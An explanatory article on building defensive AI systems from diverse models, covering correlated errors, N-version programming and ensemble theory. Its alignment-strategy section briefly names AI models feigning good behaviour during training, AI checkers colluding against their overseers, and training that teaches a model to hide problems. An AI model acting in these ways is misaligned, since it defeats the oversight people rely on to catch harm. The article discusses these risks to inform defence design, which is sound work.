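# Deliberately cultivating diversity among defensive AI systems

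## What does it mean to make defensive AI systems diverse, and why would anyone do it?

A defensive AI system is one that people use to detect, block or repair harm, whether the harm comes from attackers, faulty software or other AI systems. Making such systems diverse means building a defence out of models that differ from one another, in the hope that some will catch what others miss. Software engineers have argued since the late 1970s over whether several versions of a program are safer than one. Much of what researchers now propose for AI, and much of what worries them about it, comes from that argument.

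Defensive AI systems do different jobs. Some find and repair flaws in software. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, cites the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which the systems had to work without human help. The finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted, produced acceptable patches for 68% of those, and found eighteen real flaws that nobody had known about. In content screening, a model reads what a user sends to a chatbot and what the chatbot is about to send back, and blocks harmful material such as instructions for making a nerve agent. Other defensive systems check the work of AI models, grading a model's answer or raising an alarm about how it carries out a task. Any of these systems can miss a harmful case by passing it as safe, or raise a false alarm by flagging a safe case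 as harmful.

Most defensive AI systems start from a foundation model, a large general model that one developer trains and others adapt to many uses. The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, usually on text from the internet and other broad sources. In the next stage, fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further for a particular task or style of behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests. A developer can also train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. A model's lineage consists of its developer, its base model, its training data and any models whose outputs it learned from. Products from different companies can therefore share much of their lineage. Ghanem also includes the surrounding tools and prompts, since two unrelated models that rely on the same scanner inherit the same gaps from it.

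### How much a second checker adds

When several components fail on the same case for a shared reason, engineers speak of a common-mode failure. Its size is easy to work out for two checkers. Suppose that a harmful case gets through only if both miss it, and that each misses a share *m* of harmful cases. Let *r* be the error correlation, which is 0 if a miss by one checker gives no information about the other and 1 if they miss exactly the same cases. The chance that both miss is then

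m² + r · m · (1 − m)

The first term is the chance that two unrelated checkers both miss a harmful case. The second is the covariance of their errors, which is the added chance of a double miss due to whatever they have in common. If each checker misses 10% of harmful cases and *r* is 0, 1% get past both. If *r* is 0.39, the share rises to 0.01 + 0.39 × 0.09, or about 4.5%, so the second checker misses 45% of the cases the first one missed instead of 10%. At *r* = 1, the full 10% get past both and the second checker adds nothing.

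The value 0.39 is the mean error correlation among nine AI judges from seven model families, reported in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a mean of 0.24 across a different set of models, which would lower the double-miss rate from 4.5% to about 3.2%. Kohli's judges were labelling pairs of sentences rather than harmful requests, so the 4.5% illustrates scale and is not a forecast for any real filter.

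The difference that independence makes grows quickly as layers are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, so nine of the layers add no protection.

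A related worry is monoculture, in which many users depend on the same model or on models that behave alike. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that if one or a few AI systems provide defensive services, a single weakness could expose many targets at once. An attacker who finds such a weakness has every reason to keep using it, so an average miss rate is a poor guide to how often those attacks would succeed. The paper also points out that cybersecurity already relies on shared code and a few suppliers, so AI would deepen an existing dependence.

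### The precedent in software

Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen proposed N-version programming in the late 1970s. N teams write the same program from the same specification without consulting one another. The versions run side by side, and the system acts on the answer that most of them give. By the mid-1980s, two-version systems controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and Swedish State Railways' signals around Gothenburg. The Airbus system disconnected if the two outputs drifted too far apart, and the railway system turned the lights red when its programs disagreed. Detecting a disagreement was enough in these cases because the aircraft had backup procedures and a train can stop. A system that has to keep running needs the majority to be right, and predictions that N-version programming would be very reliable assumed that teams working separately would make unrelated mistakes.

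Knight and Leveson doubted this and tested it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in full in 1986. Advanced students at two universities, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California, each wrote their own version of the same program, which used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object and produced 241 yes-or-no results on every run. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between versions so that a common set of tests would not weed out common faults. Then all 27 versions ran on one million random cases, and the researchers compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference version.

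Individually, six of the 27 programs never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times as many as the 127 or so expected if failures were independent, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities failed together, and about half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but wrong when a computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

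Nobody had copied anyone else's work, but some inputs are hard for everyone, an explanation that Eckhardt and Lee had offered in 1985 and that Ghanem builds on. Suppose that half of all harmful cases are so easy that neither of the two checkers misses them, and that each checker misses one in five of the hard half. Each still misses 10% overall. Even if their makers never met, both checkers will miss 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2%, of all harmful cases, double the 1% expected if their misses were independent. Littlewood and Miller later showed that the effect can also run the other way. If the cases that are hard for one method are easy for another, double misses fall below the independent figure. This is the theoretical argument for choosing differences deliberately instead of leaving them to chance.

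Avizienis and several of his former students objected strongly to the experiment. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their complaints that the student programmers had followed a "casual programming process", that there were too few acceptance tests, that the problem was too small to leave room for diversity, and that a more rigorous study at the University of California, Los Angeles had got different results. The reply is persuasive on the last point. The Los Angeles study counted identical faults but did not test whether failures coincided, and different faults can still make two programs fail on the same input. A later NASA-led study, whose team included one of the critics, did test for independence and also rejected it. The reply is less persuasive about scale, because a few hundred lines of student Pascal are very different from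 an aircraft's control software, and Knight and Leveson had themselves said that the result might not extend to other programs.

Their own figures show that voting helped, and they had not claimed otherwise. A single program failed on average about 700 times per million tests, while a majority vote of three failed about 40 times. The published failure counts imply that the vote would have failed roughly once per million tests if the programs had failed independently. For systems on which lives depend, the gap between 40 failures and one matters more than the improvement from 700 to 40. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence at the low failure rates such systems require.

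### The same experiment with AI programmers

Cost kept N-version programming out of most industries, since N versions cost about N times as much to write. AI has made writing them cheap, and researchers are again testing whether separately written versions fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. In a million test cases, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the failures occurred because many versions computed the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that encloses them. The versions that failed on identical inputs included pairs from different agents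 and in different languages.

Taking a majority vote among three versions cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131, which the researchers take as strong evidence for the method. But one bad version inflated the single-version average, because its 10,469 failures make up more than half of the total. No group of three failed more than 419 times. Voting removed the freak failures of a single program, but did much less about the few hundred cases on which many programs went wrong together.

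In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to 224 programming problems from twelve models. Voting among five solutions raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain possible if the solutions had failed independently. That share fell to 24% when all five came from the same model. The choice of models made most of the difference. Rewording the prompt had almost no effect, even when it asked for unconventional solutions. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* raises the option of instructing a model to vary what it does. These results are evidence against that remedy, though writing contest programs is different from defending a network.

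### What the proposals for AI ask for

People use "diversity" to ask for several different things. Ghanem's proposal is the closest to N-version programming. Ghanem argues that the model that checks a piece of software should differ from the model that wrote it, and that someone should measure how often the two fail together instead of assuming that models with different names fail independently.

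Reis and La Cava (2025), in *Towards Integrated Alignment*, propose a different kind of diversity, which a single developer can apply to a single model. Alignment is the work of making a model behave as people intend, and under their principle of "strategic diversity", the methods used to align a model should differ from those used to check it for misalignment afterwards. They compare this to a cleaner who switches on the ceiling light in a room full of insects. Most run under the sofa, and the cleaner removes the rest. An inspector who later uses the same light will miss the insects under the sofa, which a torch would reveal. Similarly, developers who train a model until its answers look right may only have taught it to hide the problem, and they could miss this if they test it by reading its answers. Reis and La Cava favour combining behavioural methods, which look at inputs and outputs,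 with representational methods, which examine the activity inside the model.

Dung and Mai ask which techniques would fail together. They take seven ways of making a model safe and seven conditions that might defeat them:

- cost, where developers will not pay the "safety tax", meaning the money or performance that safety requires them to give up;
- capability, where models become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps;
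- deception, where a model learns early in training to feign good behaviour;
- collusion, where AI systems that should check one another cooperate against their overseers;
- emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave across the board;
- evaluation, where judging a piece of work is hardly easier than doing it;
- generalisation, where good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

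| Technique | What it involves | Conditions that defeat it, according to Dung and Mai |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate outputs, and training favours what they rate highly | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | A model does the rating, following written principles | The same five, and collusion |
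| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same five, and collusion |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns that match concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
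| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker models, whose combined work trains a stronger model | Cost, generalisation |

The techniques in the first three rows fit easily into the way developers already train models, but they overlap almost completely, so combining them adds little. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, and together they leave only generalisation fully exposed. Debate may still be hard to adopt, though, because pairing it with an easier technique doesn't reduce what it requires. The entries rest on argument rather than experiments, and Dung and Mai call the exercise exploratory. Their summary grid also marks iterated amplification as free of deception and collusion, while their discussion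 says it may be prone to both. Still, the overlap in the first three rows suggests that a panel of defenders from different companies may be less varied than its list of suppliers implies, if every company aligned its model with the same easily adopted techniques.

### Five kinds of difference, and the objections

People who want a more varied defence can look for difference in five places, and each has its own difficulty.

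- Developer: models from different companies come with different engineers and safety training, but they pick the same wrong answers more often than chance would allow, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) calls such labels weak proxies for independence.
- Data: models that learned from different material should have different gaps, but large developers draw on much the same public text and code, and anyone who poisons that material can reach all of their models.
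- Architecture: a different internal design may stumble on different cases, but it cannot supply what was missing from data that both designs learned from.
- Generation: an older model may catch what a newer one overlooks, but it is usually the weaker of the two and often an ancestor of the other.
- Narrow scope: a specialist system, built for one task and often trained only on data for it, stands further from the general models, but it is of no use outside its task.

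Other objections apply to the whole approach. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge did about as well as the panel of nine, or better, so a buyer might do well to find the best model and use only that. Models' errors also seem to become more alike as the models become more capable, so Ghanem suspects that the strongest ensembles (groups of models whose outputs are combined into one result) may be the least diverse. Reis and La Cava concede that running several methods in parallel takes more computing power, raises more false alarms and requires someone to reconcile the results. Different models might collude. Developer diversity also requires several leading developers to stay in business, which could prolong a race between them. Ghanem also observes that a panel of any size still judges each case against a specification that somebody else wrote. If the specification permits the harm, every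 model can apply it correctly and let the harm through.

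## How often do models from different developers make the same mistakes?

Two large studies in 2025 found that models from different developers make the same mistakes more often than expected by chance. Nobody yet knows how much of this is due to similarities between the models. Some questions are hard for every model, and when researchers adjusted for this in 2026, much of the excess overlap in mistakes disappeared.

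Plain agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Take two models that are each right 90% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 81% of questions. If the questions have yes-or-no answers, both will also be wrong on 1%, so they agree 82% of the time. Two models that guess at random agree only half the time. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a correction that earlier researchers had used to compare image classifiers with people:

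(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is how often the models would agree based on their accuracy alone. If the two 90% models agreed on 91% of questions, they would score (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5.

With more than two possible answers, this correction has a flaw. It treats two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they gave different wrong answers. Goel and colleagues therefore compare the answers themselves, using the probability that each model assigns to each option. If the models put average probabilities p₁ and p₂ on the right answer, and each question has *k* options, their chance agreement is

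p₁ · p₂ + (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

The first term covers cases where both models choose the right option, and the second covers cases where both happen to choose the same wrong one. If two models each assign 70% probability to the right answer on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.03, or 0.52. If they actually agree 64% of the time, they score 0.12 / 0.48, or 0.25. A score of 0 means they agree only as much as their accuracy implies.

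### Shared wrong answers on two leaderboards

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler method. It measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. The data came from two public leaderboards that use exam-style questions on academic and professional subjects. Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download), supplied answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. HELM, a Stanford University project that also covers companies' closed models, supplied answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions.

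Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would choose the same option a third of the time if they picked at random. They did so 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, and the models chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of the total. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, so someone could have bought both for variety and in effect had one model.

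The researchers used a regression to find out which pairs agree most, estimating the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. The last row of this table is the sum of their three coefficients for accuracy.

| Characteristic of the pair | Change in agreement when both are wrong, Hugging Face | Same, HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Same base architecture | +0.076 | No data |
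| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.050 | +0.135 |

On HELM, two models of average accuracy chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time if they came from different companies and about 62% if they came from the same one. Using a second supplier therefore made very little difference on HELM, whereas pairing two strong models raised the overlap by more than 13 percentage points. The characteristics in the regression explained 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM, so the models' specifications leave a good deal of their resemblance unexplained.

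### Do stronger models share more mistakes?

Goel and colleagues found the same tendency with their own measure. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group. They left out pairs from the same developer, whose models often share a base model or are trained on each other's outputs. On both benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models, and this also held within individual subjects. If the pattern continues, a buyer who builds a panel from the best models will get one of the least varied panels available.

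The trend could have a less worrying cause. As models improve, they stop making easy mistakes, and the questions they still get wrong may be ones with an especially tempting wrong answer. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect, and checking difficulty alone does not rule them out. If the official answer is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right one and be counted as making the same mistake. As models make fewer real errors, these questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

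Both of these studies also used models from 2025 or earlier. In September 2026, Ross Tieman and Evan Markou published *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, which compares 38 models, including newer ones such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They wanted to know whether the way two models write can predict whether they will fail together on unrelated tests. If so, a buyer could look for independent models without needing access to their internal workings or training data.

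They collected about 190,000 responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured the distance between models with a file-compression program. When two texts share patterns, the program needs less space for the second one after it has processed the first. If C(x) is the compressed length of text *x* and C(xy) is the compressed length of the two texts joined together, the distance is

(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / (the larger of C(x) and C(y))

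Suppose two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes. If the joined text compresses to 800 bytes, the distance is (800 − 400) / 500, or 0.8. If it compresses to 550, the distance is 0.3. Part of this distance reflects how often each model uses particular characters. To remove that part, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes in every response, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distances that could not be predicted from the shuffled ones.

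They then gave the models ten separate benchmarks, with five attempts at each question, and paired each attempt by one model with each attempt by the other. Among the pairings with at least one wrong answer, they measured how often both models gave the same wrong answer. They estimated the chance level from how often the other 36 models gave the same wrong answer to the same question, so that one tempting option would not make two models look related.

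Pairs of models whose writing differed more tended to share fewer failures. After allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank association between difference in writing and shared failures was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), where −1 would mean that shared failures always fell as the difference grew and 0 would mean no relation. The association was negative on all ten benchmarks, although the individual intervals for six of them included zero. Excess shared error, the amount above chance on a scale with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing to 0.086 among those with the least similar, so even the least similar pairs failed together more often than expected by chance.

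Excess shared error was almost the same among the pairs of models whose answers were closest in meaning (0.141) as among those whose answers were furthest apart (0.139). A buyer who asked two models for their views and got different replies would therefore learn little about whether the models fail independently.

An association of −0.216 leaves about 95% of the remaining variation between pairs unexplained, so the method is too weak to show that any particular pair is independent. The result also depends heavily on the shuffling step. Before that adjustment, greater distance was associated with slightly more shared failure. Tieman and Markou have not tested whether a panel of distant models outperforms a panel of close ones.

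### Forecasts, and errors that come from the world

The highest correlation comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to estimate the probability of a yes on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Spiro defined the error as the model's probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three function as "a single oracle with noise", and contrasts them with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

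The correlation of 0.77 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both models' errors are measured against the same outcomes. Suppose two forecasters have no idea which events will happen, and half of the events do. Each forecaster independently guesses 50% every time, give or take a random amount with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Both are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it does not. The variance of the outcomes is 0.25 and that of each forecaster's random variation is 0.04, so their errors correlate at 0.25 / 0.29, or 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 could therefore arise merely because the models lack the same information about the future.

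Spiro's data contain better evidence of a shared error. All three models overestimated the chance that the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would keep most of that bias. The models are now old, and the human forecasters on Metaculus were considerably more accurate than any of them.

### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

The leaderboard studies have the same problem. Suppose a test has 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones, and two models with nothing in common each have a 95% chance of getting an easy question right and a 30% chance with a hard one. Each will be wrong on 18 of the 100 questions. An analyst who treats all questions as equally hard will expect both to be wrong on 0.18 × 0.18 of them, or about 3. In fact, both will be wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 of the 80 easy questions and 0.7 × 0.7 of the 20 hard ones, which comes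 to 0.2 + 9.8, or 10 questions.

That is about three times the expected number. It corresponds to an error correlation of 0.46, higher than the 0.39 that Kohli found among nine AI judges. But the correlation is zero within the easy questions and within the hard ones.

Tempting wrong answers can inflate the results of Kim and colleagues in a similar way. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and 80% of the models that get it wrong choose one of them, while 10% choose each of the others. Two unrelated models that both get it wrong will choose the same option 66% of the time (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01). That is more than the 60% on HELM and about twice the one-third that the researchers used as their chance level.

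Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much this matters in practice. Nikhil Garg is also an author of the 2025 paper whose findings they re-examine. They took updated data from the same two leaderboards, with 72 models on HELM and 451 on Hugging Face, and applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest form, the chance that a model gets an item right is

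Φ(a · θ + d)

where θ is the model's ability, *d* is how easy the item is, *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the total into a probability. The researchers treated every answer option as a separate item, so the method can also allow for tempting wrong answers. They then subtracted the predicted results from the actual ones and measured the correlation in what remained.

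When all questions were assumed to be equally hard, models appeared strongly correlated, as in the earlier studies. When difficulty was allowed to vary, the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. One could conclude from the HELM results that the models err almost independently once their ability and the difficulty of the questions are known.

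Jo and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about that conclusion. The method infers how hard a question is from how many models get it wrong, with no independent measure of difficulty. If every model in a sample had learned the same mistaken rule from one textbook, they would all fail the questions that depend on that rule. The analysis would then classify those questions as hard, and the shared flaw would not show up in the results. A model that had not been trained on the textbook might answer the same questions easily.

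Similarity between models is hardest to detect when all the models in the sample are alike. When researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, they found no meaningful excess correlation. It emerged only as they added other companies' models, because the disagreements let them distinguish questions that were hard for every model from those that were hard mainly for OpenAI's. Similarly, 40 simple statistical models of one type that predicted people's incomes looked unrelated until the sample included other types.

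Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible account of questions and abilities can explain any pattern of agreement without assuming that the models depend on one another, so more data of the same kind would not settle whether they do. An analyst has to decide beforehand which sources of agreement to treat as normal. Jo and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis under several reasonable choices to see whether the conclusion holds.

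There is still some evidence that models make similar mistakes. When Jo and colleagues let the Hugging Face models vary in two kinds of ability instead of one, the models fell into two clusters. The clusters did not match overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects, but they better matched the models' origins, including who had contributed them and which family they belonged to. Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists in the Hugging Face data, but they cannot say whether it exists in HELM. Differences between pairs of models are also harder to attribute to question difficulty alone than the overall level of agreement is. All pairs faced the same questions, yet pairs from one company, or pairs that write alike, failed together more often than other pairs of similar accuracy.

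If two checkers fail on the same ten cases in 100, the damage is the same whether the cause is common training or the difficulty of the cases, but the remedy differs. If the overlap comes from training, using a model with a different lineage may remove it. If the cases are hard for all models of this type, an equally capable model from another company will fail on most of them too, and the defender needs a different method that handles those cases better.

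### What models do when they do not know

Exam-style tests also conceal a large difference between leading models in how often they guess rather than admit they do not know an answer. Most tests do not penalize wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, argued when it launched its AA-Omniscience benchmark that this kind of grading encourages developers to build models that attempt every question. AA-Omniscience deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer.

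The firm also reports how often each model guesses, which it calls the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Two Google models had the lowest rates, Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra had rates of 55% and 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

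These differences in behaviour among some of the strongest models in the world limit how many wrong answers two models can share. Suppose Argon and Astra both failed to answer the same 40 of 100 questions correctly. At these rates, Argon would answer about two of them wrongly and Astra about 24. They could then share at most about two wrong answers, even though neither knew any of the 40 answers.

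A checker that abstains when it lacks an answer is useful in a defence because a person or another system can take over the case. But abstaining does not supply the missing knowledge, and guessing rates do not show whether two models lack the same knowledge. These rates can also change quickly, so a defender cannot treat them as a fixed trait of a company's models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra. Some defenders also cannot use the most cautious models as soon as they are released. In late October, Google was offering Carbon only to selected users, as it had with Argon at launch, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

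### From exam questions to defensive work

The evidence closest to defensive work comes from experiments in which one model graded another's answers. Kim and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the answer key, so a judge marked a wrong answer as correct if it had made the same mistake. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They also underrated stronger models, because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own answers differed.

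Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. One judge, the largest of three Qwen models from Alibaba, marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model from Meta as 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across all nine judges, models that made similar mistakes to the judge received higher marks, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A defender who uses one model to check another's code or reasoning could face the same bias and miss faults that neither model recognises.

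Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. This task resembles content screening because the model judges a text against written criteria. The errors of models from different companies, measured against human ratings, had a correlation of about 0.65, and the regression showed no clear additional effect of coming from the same company. But every model's error on a résumé is calculated from the same human rating, just as the errors in Spiro's forecasts are calculated from the same outcome. If the person misjudged a résumé, all the models that judged it correctly appear to have made the same mistake.

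The leaderboard figures of 42% and 60% do not carry over to a filter that labels requests as harmful or safe. Such a filter can be wrong about a harmful request only by calling it safe, so two filters that both miss it always give the same wrong answer. A defender needs to know how often both filters miss the same request. The leaderboard figures do not measure this, because two models may rarely be wrong on the same question but usually give the same wrong answer when they are.

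Exams also count every mistake equally, whereas the operator of a filter can make it stricter, accepting more false alarms to reduce misses. In software security, a model has to search for flaws, usually with the help of other programs, rather than choose from a list of options. Researchers can directly compare which flaws different systems find. Tieman and Markou caution that tools, memory and communication between agents could increase or reduce the differences they measured. In many defensive tasks, an opponent also chooses the cases and will favour those that the defence handles badly.

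Multiple-choice results are still an easy way to narrow the list of candidates. They can expose near-duplicates such as the Google and Writer models, and Tieman and Markou's results suggest that some differences between models carry over from one kind of task to another. To measure the overlap that matters, a defender has to run the candidate checkers on the same known harmful cases and count the cases that two checkers both miss. Repeating the count for each type of attack would help show whether the overlap comes from a few hard types or occurs across all of them.

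## When does theory say that a diverse group of models beats its best member?

No theorem guarantees that a diverse group of models will beat its best member. The weaker guarantee is that a group that averages its members' numerical predictions always does at least as well as its members do on average. Whether a group also beats its best member depends on how unequal the members are, where their errors fall and how the group combines their outputs.

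### Averaging numbers

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, measured disagreement by how far the members' outputs vary around the group's output, and worked out exactly what that disagreement is worth. Suppose several models predict a number whose true value is *y*. Let *q* be one model's prediction and *M* the mean of all the predictions. The model's error has two parts:

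q − y = (q − M) + (M − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(q − y)² = (q − M)² + 2(q − M)(M − y) + (M − y)²

Now average over all the models. The middle term disappears, because the models' deviations from their own mean add up to zero. The first term becomes the spread of the predictions, and the last is the group's squared error. Rearranging gives

group error = average member error − spread

If the true value is 10 and two models predict 8 and 14, their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. The group predicts 11 and each model is 3 away from that, so the spread is 9 and the group's squared error is 1. If the first model predicts 12 instead of 8, the models' squared errors are still 4 and 16, but the group predicts 13, the spread is 1, and the group's squared error is 9.

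The individual models are equally accurate in both cases. In the first, they err on opposite sides of the truth, so averaging partly cancels their errors. In the second, both estimates are too high, and averaging cannot correct an error that every member shares. Spiro's three forecasting models had this problem because they all overestimated the chance of a yes.

The spread can never be negative, so the group cannot do worse than its average member. But the second group, with an error of 9, does much worse than its better member, whose error is 4. To beat its best member, a group needs a spread larger than the gap between the average error and the best member's error. Here that gap is 6, so the first group's spread of 9 is large enough, but the second group's spread of 1 is not. The gap widens when one model is much better than the rest, so such a group needs a larger spread to beat its best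 member.

An operator can measure the spread without knowing any of the right answers. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that the members' average squared error is at least as large as the spread, because the group's own squared error cannot fall below zero. Wide disagreement therefore means that some members are badly wrong, but members that agree closely may still all be wrong. Krogh and Vedelsby used disagreement to pick new training examples. Each time, they added whichever of 800 random inputs five networks disagreed on most, and the group learned better than it did from examples picked at random.

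*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to several other ways of scoring predictions, provided that the group combines its outputs in a way that matches the score. The paper also showed which kind of error a group can remove. A model's bias is the error in its typical prediction, which remains however often its developer retrains it. Its variance is how much its predictions change from one training run to the next. If all the members belong to one family, such as retrained copies of one model or networks with the same architecture, the group keeps their average bias and reduces only the variance. Members from sufficiently different families can also bring the group's bias below the members' average.

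### Voting on categories

Verdicts such as "harmful" and "safe" cannot offset each other as numbers can. Wood and colleagues prove that when each verdict is scored only as right or wrong, the gain from combining models depends on the correct answers as well as on how much the models disagree, whatever rule is used to combine them.

When three checkers decide by majority vote, the same amount of disagreement can help or hurt. If two are right and one is wrong on a request, the members' average error is one third but the vote is right, so combining them removes an error of one third. If only one is right, the average error is two thirds and the vote is wrong, so combining them adds an error of one third. In 2010, Brown and Kuncheva named the first case good diversity and the second bad diversity.

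*Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) lists every way in which three classifiers could each be right on exactly 18 of 30 cases, 563 possible teams in all. The table compares four of these teams with the average result for independent members.

| Team of three, each 60% accurate | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Error correlation | Majority vote right |
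|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical members | 18 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 60% |
| Worst possible team | 12 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0.17 | 40% |
| Independent members | 6.5 | 13.0 | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 65% |
| An example from Kuncheva and Whitaker | 7 | 10 | 13 | 0 | −0.06 | 57% |
| Best possible team | 0 | 27 | 0 | 3 | −0.25 | 90% |

The worst team is much more diverse than a team of three identical members, yet its vote is right 20 percentage points less often. On 18 of the cases, one member has the right answer and the other two outvote it. The team in Kuncheva and Whitaker's example has a slightly negative error correlation, which looks better than independence, but its vote is still less accurate than any one of its members. A low correlation alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a vote will help.

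Kuncheva and Whitaker also tested whether any of ten measures of diversity could predict the gain from voting. In simulated teams where every pair of members was about equally related, all ten closely tracked the gain over the best member, with rank correlations above 0.93. They then built 14,700 teams of three classifiers to recognise malignant breast tumours, giving each member different measurements of the same tissue. No measure had a correlation above 0.38 with the gain from majority voting, which is too low to help choose a team. The gains were small, which made them hard to predict. Real teams also tend to be uneven, for instance with two closely related members and one that differs from both, and a single average hides this. A defender who has labelled cases would do better to run the vote on them and count the errors than to rely on a diversity score.

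### When every checker has to fail

Many defences let any one checker block a request instead of taking a majority vote, so harm gets through only when every checker misses it. Two models from research on software reliability describe how often this happens, and they apply to checkers as well as to programs.

Eckhardt and Lee's model, published in 1985, starts from the difficulty of each case. Let *h* be the chance that a checker built by a randomly chosen team misses a particular case. If two teams work independently, the chance that both their checkers miss it is *h*². Averaged over all cases, the rate of double misses is

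average of h² = (average of h)² + variance of h

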